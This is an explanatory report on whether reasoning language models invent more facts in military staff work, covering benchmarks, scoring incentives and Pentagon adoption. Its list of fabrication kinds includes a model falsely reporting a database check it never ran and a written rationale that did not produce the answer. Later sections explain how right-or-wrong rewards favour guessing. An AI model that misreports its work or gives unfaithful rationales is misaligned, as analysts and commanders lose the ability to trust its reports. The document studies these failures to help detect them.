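# Whether reasoning models reduce or increase fabrication in analytic military tasks

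## Reasoning models, kinds of fabrication, and what a military staff analyses

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The approach became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and most leading commercial models now work this way. Armed forces have begun to use such models for staff work, the reading, summarising, estimating and planning that officers do to help a commander decide.

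Intermediate steps help reasoning models do better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and other tasks in which each result depends on the one before. On some tests of plain fact, they have done worse. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave more false answers to questions about people than the older o1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated (produced plausible but unsupported output) more than ordinary ones, as well as studies in which step-by-step reasoning helped to detect or reduce hallucination.

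These results need not conflict, since they often concern different tasks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a stronger reasoning model with more factual errors may differ from the model it is compared with in training data and rewards as well as in reasoning. The difference between tasks matters to a military staff because a single planning document can require both a general's career history and a chain of time-and-distance calculations.

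### How a reasoning model differs from an ordinary one

Researchers first got intermediate steps out of ordinary models by asking for them. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked examples, or simply adds an instruction to think step by step. A reasoning model needs no such request. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a prompt *x* and a context *C* go into the model *M*, and two things come out:

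*T*, *A* = *M*(*x*, *C*)

*A* is the answer and *T* is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model writes before the answer. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models, apart from a few experimental designs. Developers make a reasoning model by training a finished chat model further.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more probable. The rule can score each step of the trace (a process reward) or score the whole output once (an outcome reward). DeepSeek-R1 popularised a simpler outcome reward, a fixed check that usually marks the result right or wrong. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 42, and three of them end in 42. Those three score one and the rest score zero. Training then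 favours text like the three, including any false statements in their traces, because the check covers only the final answer.

Distillation is a cheaper method. The developer trains a model on another model's outputs, so that it learns to write similar traces without repeating the trial and scoring. Many developers combine the two methods, and they tend to change the data, the rewards and the treatment of intermediate steps all at once. Yu and colleagues therefore warn against treating a label such as "RL-only" as a single cause. They also define reasoning models more broadly, to include systems that sample several solutions or use outside tools.

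Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. For example, Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the version of Grok the Pentagon offers its staff has "auto, fast and expert" modes. Raising the effort on one model is a different change from replacing an ordinary model with a reasoning model, and evidence about one change does not establish the effect of the other.

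Depending on the product, users see the full trace, a summary of it, or nothing. A summary can help a reader check an answer, but it cannot establish what happened in the steps it leaves out. Even a full trace is limited as evidence, because displayed reasoning is generated text and, as Yu and colleagues put it, "not necessarily a transcript of hidden computation". A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong, because the model may have followed a bad argument, and a trace can be right without being faithful.

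### What counts as fabrication

Fabrication is unsupported content that a model presents as fact, as sourced or as work done. The term does not imply intent. Yu and colleagues define hallucination in much the same way, as generated content that lacks support under "the task's stated reference frame". That frame determines what counts as support. In a grounded task, where every claim must rest on documents supplied to the model, a statement can be true and still count as unsupported because it came from somewhere else. For an open question, failing to find a source for a claim does not show that the claim is false, and the right label may be "unknown".

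Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often report a hallucination rate, but they define it differently. Some divide wrong answers by the total number of questions, while others divide them by the number of questions the model tried to answer. The difference matters when a model abstains, meaning it declines to answer or replies that the answer is not known.

Several other failures look like fabrication. If a patrol reports that a bridge will bear 60 tonnes when it bears only 40, a model that repeats the figure has passed on the patrol's honest error. A summary that omits the only report of a minefield contains nothing invented, though the omission could cause more deaths than an invented detail would. Showing deception takes more evidence than showing either of these failures. Yu and colleagues reserve the word for cases with signs of goal-directed concealment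 or strategic misrepresentation, and they note that a false, persistent or self-contradictory answer does not establish intent.

Fabrication itself comes in at least five kinds. Take a brigade staff that is planning a river crossing against an enemy brigade.

1. A false fact from memory: asked about the enemy commander, the model names a staff college that the officer never attended.
2. A claim added to supplied documents: three patrol reports mention tanks on the far bank, and the model's summary counts nine, though no report gives a number.
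3. An invalid inference: no report mentions air defences, and the model concludes that there are none.
4. A false report of work done: the model states that it checked the crossing times against the engineers' database, but it ran no query.
5. A rationale that did not produce the answer: a remark in the prompt that the commander likes the northern site tips the model towards that site, while the written rationale discusses only the current and the banks.

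These are kept apart because each needs a different check. Someone has to look up the staff college in an outside source. Checking the tank count takes only the three patrol reports, and checking the air-defence conclusion takes only careful reading, since the flaw is in the argument itself. A log of the model's actions will show whether it queried the database. The rationale is the hardest to check, because closer reading can't show whether it explains the recommendation, even if the two agree perfectly. Someone has to change the input, for instance by deleting the remark about the commander's preference, and see whether the recommendation changes.

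The kinds also combine. Yu and colleagues record separately whether a model reuses an earlier error in later steps, which matters in any long analysis. Once the nine tanks are in the summary, a model can correctly calculate how many anti-tank missiles the crossing needs, and a reviewer will find no mistake in any step after the first.

### The staff work at issue

Five tasks cover most of this analytic work. They differ in how much written material the staff can give the model and in how many steps it takes to get from that material to a conclusion.

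| Task | What the staff produces | Fabrication that threatens it most |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of a foreign commander | A short account of an officer's career, habits and likely decisions | False facts from memory; invalid inferences from career to intentions |
| Summary of reports | A condensed version of patrol, incident or intelligence reports | Claims added to the documents |
| Intelligence assessment | A judgment on what an adversary is doing or will do, and how likely it is | Claims added to the documents; invalid inferences; rationales that did not produce the judgment |
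| Mission analysis | A statement of tasks, facts, assumptions, limits and risks, made before anyone proposes a course of action | Claims added to the higher headquarters' order; false facts from memory; invalid inferences |
| Staff estimate | One section's view, in logistics for instance, of whether it can support each option | Invalid inferences; false reports of calculations or checks |

The profile is the task most prone to invented facts. Little public information exists about many foreign officers below the top rank, so a model without documents has little to recall but may still write a fluent biography. Giving the model a file on the officer makes the profile closer to a grounded task, and the main danger is then that the model adds details that are not in the file.

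Summaries look safer, and earlier military studies favoured this use. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft Copilot a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report to summarise, and judged that it performed well. They also found that its answers about military uses changed from day to day for no apparent reason. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a non-reasoning model several generations old, so the result is better evidence about which tasks suit language models than about how well today's models perform. The risk in a summary also depends on whether its reader checks the originals. An officer who asks for a summary usually wants to avoid reading them, and without them cannot tell that a claim has been added.

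Mission analysis deserves the most care because the later steps of planning depend on it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a planning phase with four parts: mission analysis, the development of courses of action, their analysis through wargaming and risk assessment, and the decision between them. Intelligence preparation of the battlefield runs alongside these. In it, the staff studies the ground and the enemy's capabilities and predicts what the enemy is likely to do. Park and colleagues warn that imprecise preparation makes these predictions less accurate, and that manoeuvre plans based on them may then fail. A fabricated limit in the mission analysis does similar damage. If a model reads into the order a ban on crossing before dawn, the staff may never develop a night crossing, and no later wargame will reveal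 the omission.

A staff estimate is narrower but involves a lot of arithmetic, such as fuel per vehicle, vehicles per hour and hours of darkness. A reasoning model has an obvious advantage over an ordinary one here. But it may also generate false statements that it ran a calculation or consulted a table, and a busy section chief has little reason to doubt a figure shown with its working.

### What US analytic standards ask of a product

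The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has two directives on what a finished analysis must give its reader. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which cover sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives, logic and accuracy, among other things. According to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards were last approved in June 2023.

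The rule that matters most for fabrication requires analysts to distinguish underlying intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an assumption holds up the argument or fills an important gap, the product should state it openly and explain what follows if it proves wrong. An analyst who had no tank count would have to write "we assume about nine tanks" and take responsibility for the consequences. If a model inserts that number into a summary, it presents an assumption as evidence, and nobody will ask what follows if the number is wrong.

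Directive 203 also defines terms for how likely an event is. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99, with matching terms at the lower end of the scale. Confidence refers to the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, and an analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could write "the enemy brigade will very likely withdraw by Friday" and then, in a separate sentence, "we have low confidence in this judgment, which rests on one intercepted call". A language model can easily imitate both sentences, but one report is not enough to check its calibration, meaning whether its "very likely" events happen 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

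Another of the nine standards complicates the use of abstention to reduce fabrication: analysts should not avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model that abstained from every hard question would fabricate very little, but it would be useless under this standard. Under the directive, analysts should state the gaps in their knowledge and still make a judgment at the right level of likelihood, which is harder than guessing or declining to answer.

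ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original suitable source and must carry an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. A source descriptor then covers how accurate and complete the source is, how old its information is, whether it had access, and whether deception or bias may have affected it. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, the analyst must take that description from the source document and flag any substantial change. These rules help expose invented sources, since a reader who follows a fabricated citation will find nothing. They work less well when a real source is cited for a claim it does not contain, because only a reader who opens the report will notice.

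In a crisis or a fast-moving operation, an exception allows an agency to issue a product before its sourcing is complete, provided that it reissues the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A staff is also most tempted to rely on a model in these conditions, and a commander may act long before the full sourcing arrives. In December 2024, ODNI also announced a standard for publicly and commercially available information. MeriTalk reported that the standard extends to generative AI tools.

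Both directives apply only to the intelligence agencies, including those within the armed services, and Directive 206 covers only designated types of product that leave the agency that made them. An operations officer's mission analysis or a logistics section's estimate would ordinarily fall outside both. The directives' requirements for coherent reasoning and adequate support apply to the written product, so a rationale that had no part in producing a model's judgment could still meet them.

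### Which models armed forces use in late 2026

The main American system is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian employees and contractors of the US defence department access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that all three have clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of ChatGPT Mil.

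Its announcement gives no model version, which makes it hard to match the military products to published test results, but the commercial Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok lines all include reasoning models. Among the military products, Grok for Government most clearly includes one, as it offers "deep-thinking inference" and selectable modes. Users choose between the products partly by task. One defence official, in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work.

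GenAI.mil is widely used, though reported user counts differ. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them roughly daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, attributes its higher figure of more than 2 million to another official. Neither figure shows how much of the use is analysis rather than administrative work such as travel forms. Some of the use clearly reaches staff products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who described an order that subordinates run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

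During 2026 the department moved classified work away from Anthropic's Claude, on which it had relied, after a dispute over the company's insistence on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By September, about 90 per cent of that work had moved to other suppliers, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. He added that users of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for military intelligence and operations, now had ChatGPT and Grok. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks more generally.

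Computing capacity may limit how much reasoning those users get. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that limits on capacity would be hard to overcome and that the department should match model size to the task to cut running costs. Long reasoning traces are expensive, so cutting costs could mean using smaller models or lower reasoning effort for routine staff work. In November the Pentagon renamed the office Stanley had led the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported the Pentagon's assurance that existing programmes continue.

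Much less is public about allied forces. Johansson and Riihonen describe a NATO research group on military applications of language models. The group lists hallucination among the behaviours of commercial models that armed forces least want. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and a university, propose a system in which a language model interprets the operation plan as part of mission analysis. The system is only a design, and they concede that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature comparable systems elsewhere are.

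## Invented facts about people and other things recalled from memory

False facts recalled from memory are the main danger in a profile of a foreign commander. The best-known result on them comes from PersonQA, a test about people, and OpenAI (2025) published it in the system card (the safety report issued with a new model) for o3 and o4-mini. On this test, o3 gave wrong answers about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI no longer runs o3 in production, but the result still needs careful interpretation because o3 also answered many questions that o1 did not.

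### PersonQA and the step from o1 to o3

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of how well models recall publicly available facts about people. Little else about it is known outside the company. The card describes it in one sentence, without sample questions, the number of questions or who the people are. It reports an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16 for o1, compared with 0.59 and 0.33 for o3, and 0.36 and 0.48 for the smaller o4-mini.

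These figures could be fractions of the attempted answers or of all the questions. According to the card, PersonQA measures accuracy "on attempted answers". Each model's right and wrong answers should then add up to 100 per cent, but o1's add up to 63. The figures make more sense as fractions of all the questions, with the remainder left unanswered. The table below uses that reading, and its last two columns depend on it. The table also includes SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, which OpenAI ran on the same models.

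| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o1 left more than a third of the questions unanswered and o3 left about one in twelve. The share of given answers that were wrong also rose, from 25 per cent for o1 to 36 per cent for o3. Each change accounts for roughly half of o3's 17 extra errors per hundred questions. If o3 had answered 92 questions per hundred with o1's error share, it would have got about 23 wrong, seven more than o1 did. The other ten errors come from its higher error share. Doing the calculation in the opposite order attributes ten errors to the extra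 answering and seven to the higher error share.

The two changes are probably connected. If o1 tended to leave the hardest questions unanswered, any model that attempted them would get more of its answers wrong. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. These totals would result if o3 matched o1 on every question o1 attempted, then guessed at 29 others and got about four in ten right. They could also result if o3 had become worse at some facts that o1 knew and better at others. We can't tell which happened without results for individual questions, and the card gives only totals.

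OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The company called the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said that understanding the cause would take more research. The SimpleQA figures fit this explanation fairly well, since o3 answered nearly every question and the share of its answers that were wrong was only about three points higher than o1's. OpenAI had expected o4-mini's poor result, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

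Whether o3 was the worse model for questions about people depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Because o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true for someone brainstorming names to look up. It is very unlikely to be true for a file on an enemy commander, where a gap prompts someone to find the answer and a false entry doesn't.

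PersonQA also cannot show whether reasoning is to blame, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. The result shows a change from one generation to the next, but not whether training caused it.

### What changed with GPT-5

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covered a new family of models. Its section on hallucination has no PersonQA results, so the published comparison on that test ends with o3 and o4-mini. It gives SimpleQA results for seven models, all without web access. Two of them, gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o, are ordinary models, and the other five are reasoning models. The final column again assumes that OpenAI calculated its rates as percentages of all questions. The right and wrong answers never add up to more than 100 per cent, which is consistent with that assumption.

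| Model | Reasoning model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Yes | 11% | 31% | 58% |

The two large reasoning models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the two ordinary models. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning models invent more facts, although these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Small gaps in the table mean little, because scores for the same model can vary between reports. In the April card, o3 scored 49 per cent right and 51 per cent wrong on the same test, each five points worse than in the table. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from their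 latest versions and may change.

The small models changed the most. The accuracy of gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly below that of o4-mini, but its wrong answers fell from 75 to 26 per cent of questions because it left about half of them unanswered. A small model evidently does not have to invent an answer when it lacks the knowledge. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, however, it was still wrong slightly more than half the time (26 of every 48 answers). This error rate matters if armed forces move routine work to smaller models to save computing capacity, as the Pentagon's then AI chief suggested in September.

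Each SimpleQA question has a single fact as its answer. For longer answers, OpenAI took prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact prompts call for detailed accounts of particular things, such as people or places, or of broad concepts, while FActScore prompts call for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had o3 list every relevant factual claim in a response, then gave the claims in batches of ten to another run of o3, which used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. This hallucination rate is an error rate per claim, so it can't be compared with the SimpleQA figures.

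When the models could not browse, OpenAI found errors in 24.2 per cent of o3's claims in the biographies and 3.7 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. With browsing, the rates fell to 5.7 and 1.0 per cent. The pattern was similar on LongFact, but the error rates without browsing were much lower.

| Prompts | o3, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
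| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

In every row, o3's error rate is more than five times that of its successor, but on SimpleQA the two models were only six points apart. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can lower its error rate by leaving out uncertain facts, such as a date of birth, even if its recall is no better, whereas each SimpleQA question is about a fixed fact. The error rate per claim also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography of three safe sentences could score perfectly.

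Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. Without browsing, a biography with 40 separate claims would contain about ten false ones at o3's rate and one or two at gpt-5-thinking's. If errors fell independently, roughly three in four such biographies by gpt-5-thinking would contain at least one false claim, compared with about one in three with browsing.

OpenAI also tested prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. An automatic grader with web access checked the responses for major and minor errors. The share of claims containing an error was 65 per cent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26 per cent lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major error was 78 and 44 per cent lower, respectively. The larger improvement was between the two reasoning models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and it started from o3's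 high error rates.

Later system cards include less about factual accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, has no safety test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a different test, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings.

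OpenAI cautions that the error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use because it picked conversations prone to hallucination. The selection could also favor a newer model over Sol, because some of the conversations may have been chosen for errors that Sol itself made. The test also covers only errors that users noticed, and users easily miss errors such as an invented staff college in the biography of an obscure colonel.

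### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

The most useful current evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company independent of the developers that tests commercial models. It launched a benchmark of factual recall in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The questions were designed to measure both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in that knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones favour models that attempt every question, which gives companies a reason to train models to do so.

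In October 2026 the company replaced the benchmark with version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version has 3,000 questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer in their own words and without tools. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If *C*, *W*, *P* and *N* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the three scores are:

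Accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *P* + *N*)

Hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *P* + *N*)

Net score = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *P* + *N*)

The hallucination rate needs the most careful interpretation because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one therefore has a rate of 100 per cent, while a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero.

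This definition changes the ranking on PersonQA. The rates would be 30 per cent for o1, 80 per cent for o3 and 75 per cent for o4-mini, so o3 looks worse than o4-mini even though it gave fewer wrong answers per hundred questions (33, against 48 for o4-mini).

Two current models make the same point. In the latest standings, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads on accuracy with 79 per cent and on net score with 67. The difference between the two is its share of wrong answers, about 12 per cent. It failed to give a correct answer to 21 per cent of the questions, so its hallucination rate must be about 12 divided by 21, or 57 per cent. (The published figures are rounded, and the true value could be anywhere from 51 to 63.)

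Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list at 4 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4 per cent of all questions, whatever its accuracy. The company's summary of the standings doesn't give that accuracy. But Carbon is outside the top three, and third place has a net score of 64, so Carbon answered at most about 66 per cent of the questions correctly. It must have left at least a third unanswered or partly answered, compared with about 9 per cent for Fable.

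Fable knows more than Carbon but guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, while Carbon almost never guesses. Neither is simply more truthful. Fable has the higher net score because under that measure each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If Carbon's accuracy were 60 per cent, for instance, it would overtake Fable once a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a right one did good, which is often the case in an intelligence section.

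Fable 5.2 also takes second and third place on accuracy and on net score, at lower effort settings. On hallucination rate, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, matches Carbon's 4 per cent, and LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8 per cent. Its name suggests it has about 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A model that small can recall few facts, so a buyer can conclude from its low rate only that it seldom guesses.

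These standings do not transfer neatly to GenAI.mil, because the public announcements do not establish that its version of Gemini is Carbon or Argon.

Recall has improved quickly since the benchmark's launch. In November 2025, all but three of the models that Artificial Analysis tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate at launch, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it guessed less. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current leader has a score of 67 on a new version of the question set, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions directly, but most models score lower on the new one, so the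 gap probably understates the progress.

The tendency to guess can change quickly, as it did between two of OpenAI's models. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it cannot have achieved the lower rate just by refusing more questions. It correctly answered some of the questions Sol had failed and guessed far less often on the others. Both are reasoning models, and Astra succeeded Sol in the same product line, so reasoning evidently does not require a high rate of guessing.

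### How far to trust the graders

In nearly all of these tests, a language model judges whether another model's answer is true. OpenAI checked the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations by asking people to independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75 per cent of the claims. OpenAI found that where they disagreed, the grader tended to identify errors the people had missed, and it took this as grounds for confidence in the grader.

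Both parts of that could be true, but 75 per cent is low for measuring rare events. If about one claim in a hundred is false, a grader that wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred will double the measured error rate. The percentages for a single model are therefore less reliable than the comparisons between models, since the same grader marked both models and would distort a comparison only if it treated them differently.

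On LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded both its own answers and those of its successor. Any bias towards its own answers should have helped o3, but it still did more than five times worse. The successor's advantage therefore seems real, although the exact figures may not be reliable.

AA-Omniscience is easier to grade because each question has a reference answer. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the grader from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its "strong agreement with human judgment" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the announcement gives no figure for that agreement. It reports that most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall Intelligence Index. This is only mildly reassuring, because two other tests in the index changed graders at the same time and the hallucination rate now has a weight of just 5 per cent. A shift of ten points in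 a model's hallucination rate would move the index by half a point.

The questions are another source of error. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original version says that an agent built on a language model wrote them from the source material. For version 1.1, the company corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. There is no sign that developers have distorted the results by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

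### A commander's biography and an order of battle

FActScore is the closest of these tests to profiling a commander, since it has models write biographies. However, its subjects are notable people, whom the press and reference works cover at length. A chief of defence staff might have that much coverage, but most brigade commanders would not. A model's tendency to invent a career for a brigade commander depends mainly on how readily it abstains, and a test on famous people reveals little about that.

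The form of the request probably matters as well. In a free-form biography, the model can leave out facts it lacks. A profile template with boxes for date of birth, staff college and previous commands works more like SimpleQA, because the model must supply specific facts. If a model fills in the template from memory, every box should at least accept "unknown".

An order of battle lists a force's units with their commanders, equipment, strength and locations. It is a large set of short facts, so the short-answer tests are the better guide. If a staff wanted 90 entries, three for each of 30 units, and a model performed as Claude Fable 5.2 does on AA-Omniscience, about 71 entries would be right, 11 would be wrong, and 8 would be blank or incomplete. A model that guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Carbon would make no more than about four errors but would leave 30 or more entries blank or incomplete.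 The staff could give those blanks to its collectors as questions, but it could find the first model's 11 wrong entries only by checking all 82 it filled in.

The example overstates how well both models would do, because none of these benchmarks uses military holdings. The six subject areas of AA-Omniscience do not include military affairs, and the leading model at launch varied by area. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. A model that does well on case law could therefore do badly on artillery regiments. Much of what a staff knows about an enemy's units is also classified and should never have been in a commercial model's training data.

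Models can also recall facts that are out of date, because units move and officers change posts after the training data ends. If a brigade got a new commander last month, the model may name the previous one without any sign of doubt. This is closer to repeating an outdated report than to inventing something, but the entry in the order of battle is just as wrong.

Browsing helps with both age and obscurity, and it cut o3's errors in biographies by about three quarters. On a classified network with no access to the public web, the results without browsing are the better guide, unless the model is connected to the staff's own files. The task is then a grounded one, with different risks.

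A staff could test a model's recall itself by turning a hundred facts from its own holdings into questions, putting them to the model on a suitably classified network, and counting the right, wrong and unanswered replies. Including questions about a few officers who do not exist would show whether the model invents careers. A hundred questions would give a rough error rate. If the model got 12 wrong, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

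Even a fact that a model recalls correctly has limited use in a finished product, because it comes without the retrievable source that the US sourcing directive requires. An analyst can treat it as a lead and look for a supporting document.

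## Whether training a model to reason makes it invent more

PersonQA could not show whether reasoning training causes fabrication, because o1 and o3 had both been through it. The case against the training rests on how developers score a model's attempts, and it has four steps:

1. Reasoning training rewards final answers.
2. Rewards of this kind favour a guess over an abstention.
3. A model that guesses when it is unsure fabricates.
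4. Reasoning training therefore raises fabrication.

The first step fits the kind of reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1, but it fits distilled models less well because they may never receive a reward. Simple arithmetic supports the second and third steps. The fourth is the weakest, because we cannot infer from a pressure towards guessing how often a fully trained model guesses, or how many of those guesses are wrong.

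### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models are rewarded for guessing, like students taking an exam that gives zero for both blanks and mistakes. Suppose an intelligence section asks what year an enemy commander took over a brigade, and the model's best candidate has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 30 points and puts about 70 false dates in the file.

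The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some target *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right:

Expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. "I don't know" always scores zero, so the model should answer where the table below shows a positive number and abstain where it shows a negative one.

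| Target *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of an answer with a 30% chance | Score of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, which gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way.

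An outcome reward affects training directly, whereas benchmarks affect it only through the models that developers choose to build and release. In the earlier example, three of eight attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, the three right attempts get a weight of about +1.29 and the other five get about −0.77. If one of those five was "I don't know", training discourages it as much as each of the four wrong numbers.

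However, the argument also applies to ordinary models. Developers have long trained and compared them with the same kind of scoring, and models produce false facts before they receive any reward. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A model cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts. Nor can it work out which staff college an obscure colonel attended, so reasoning will not recover that fact if the training data did not contain it.

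Reasoning can also remove errors. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials, it answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

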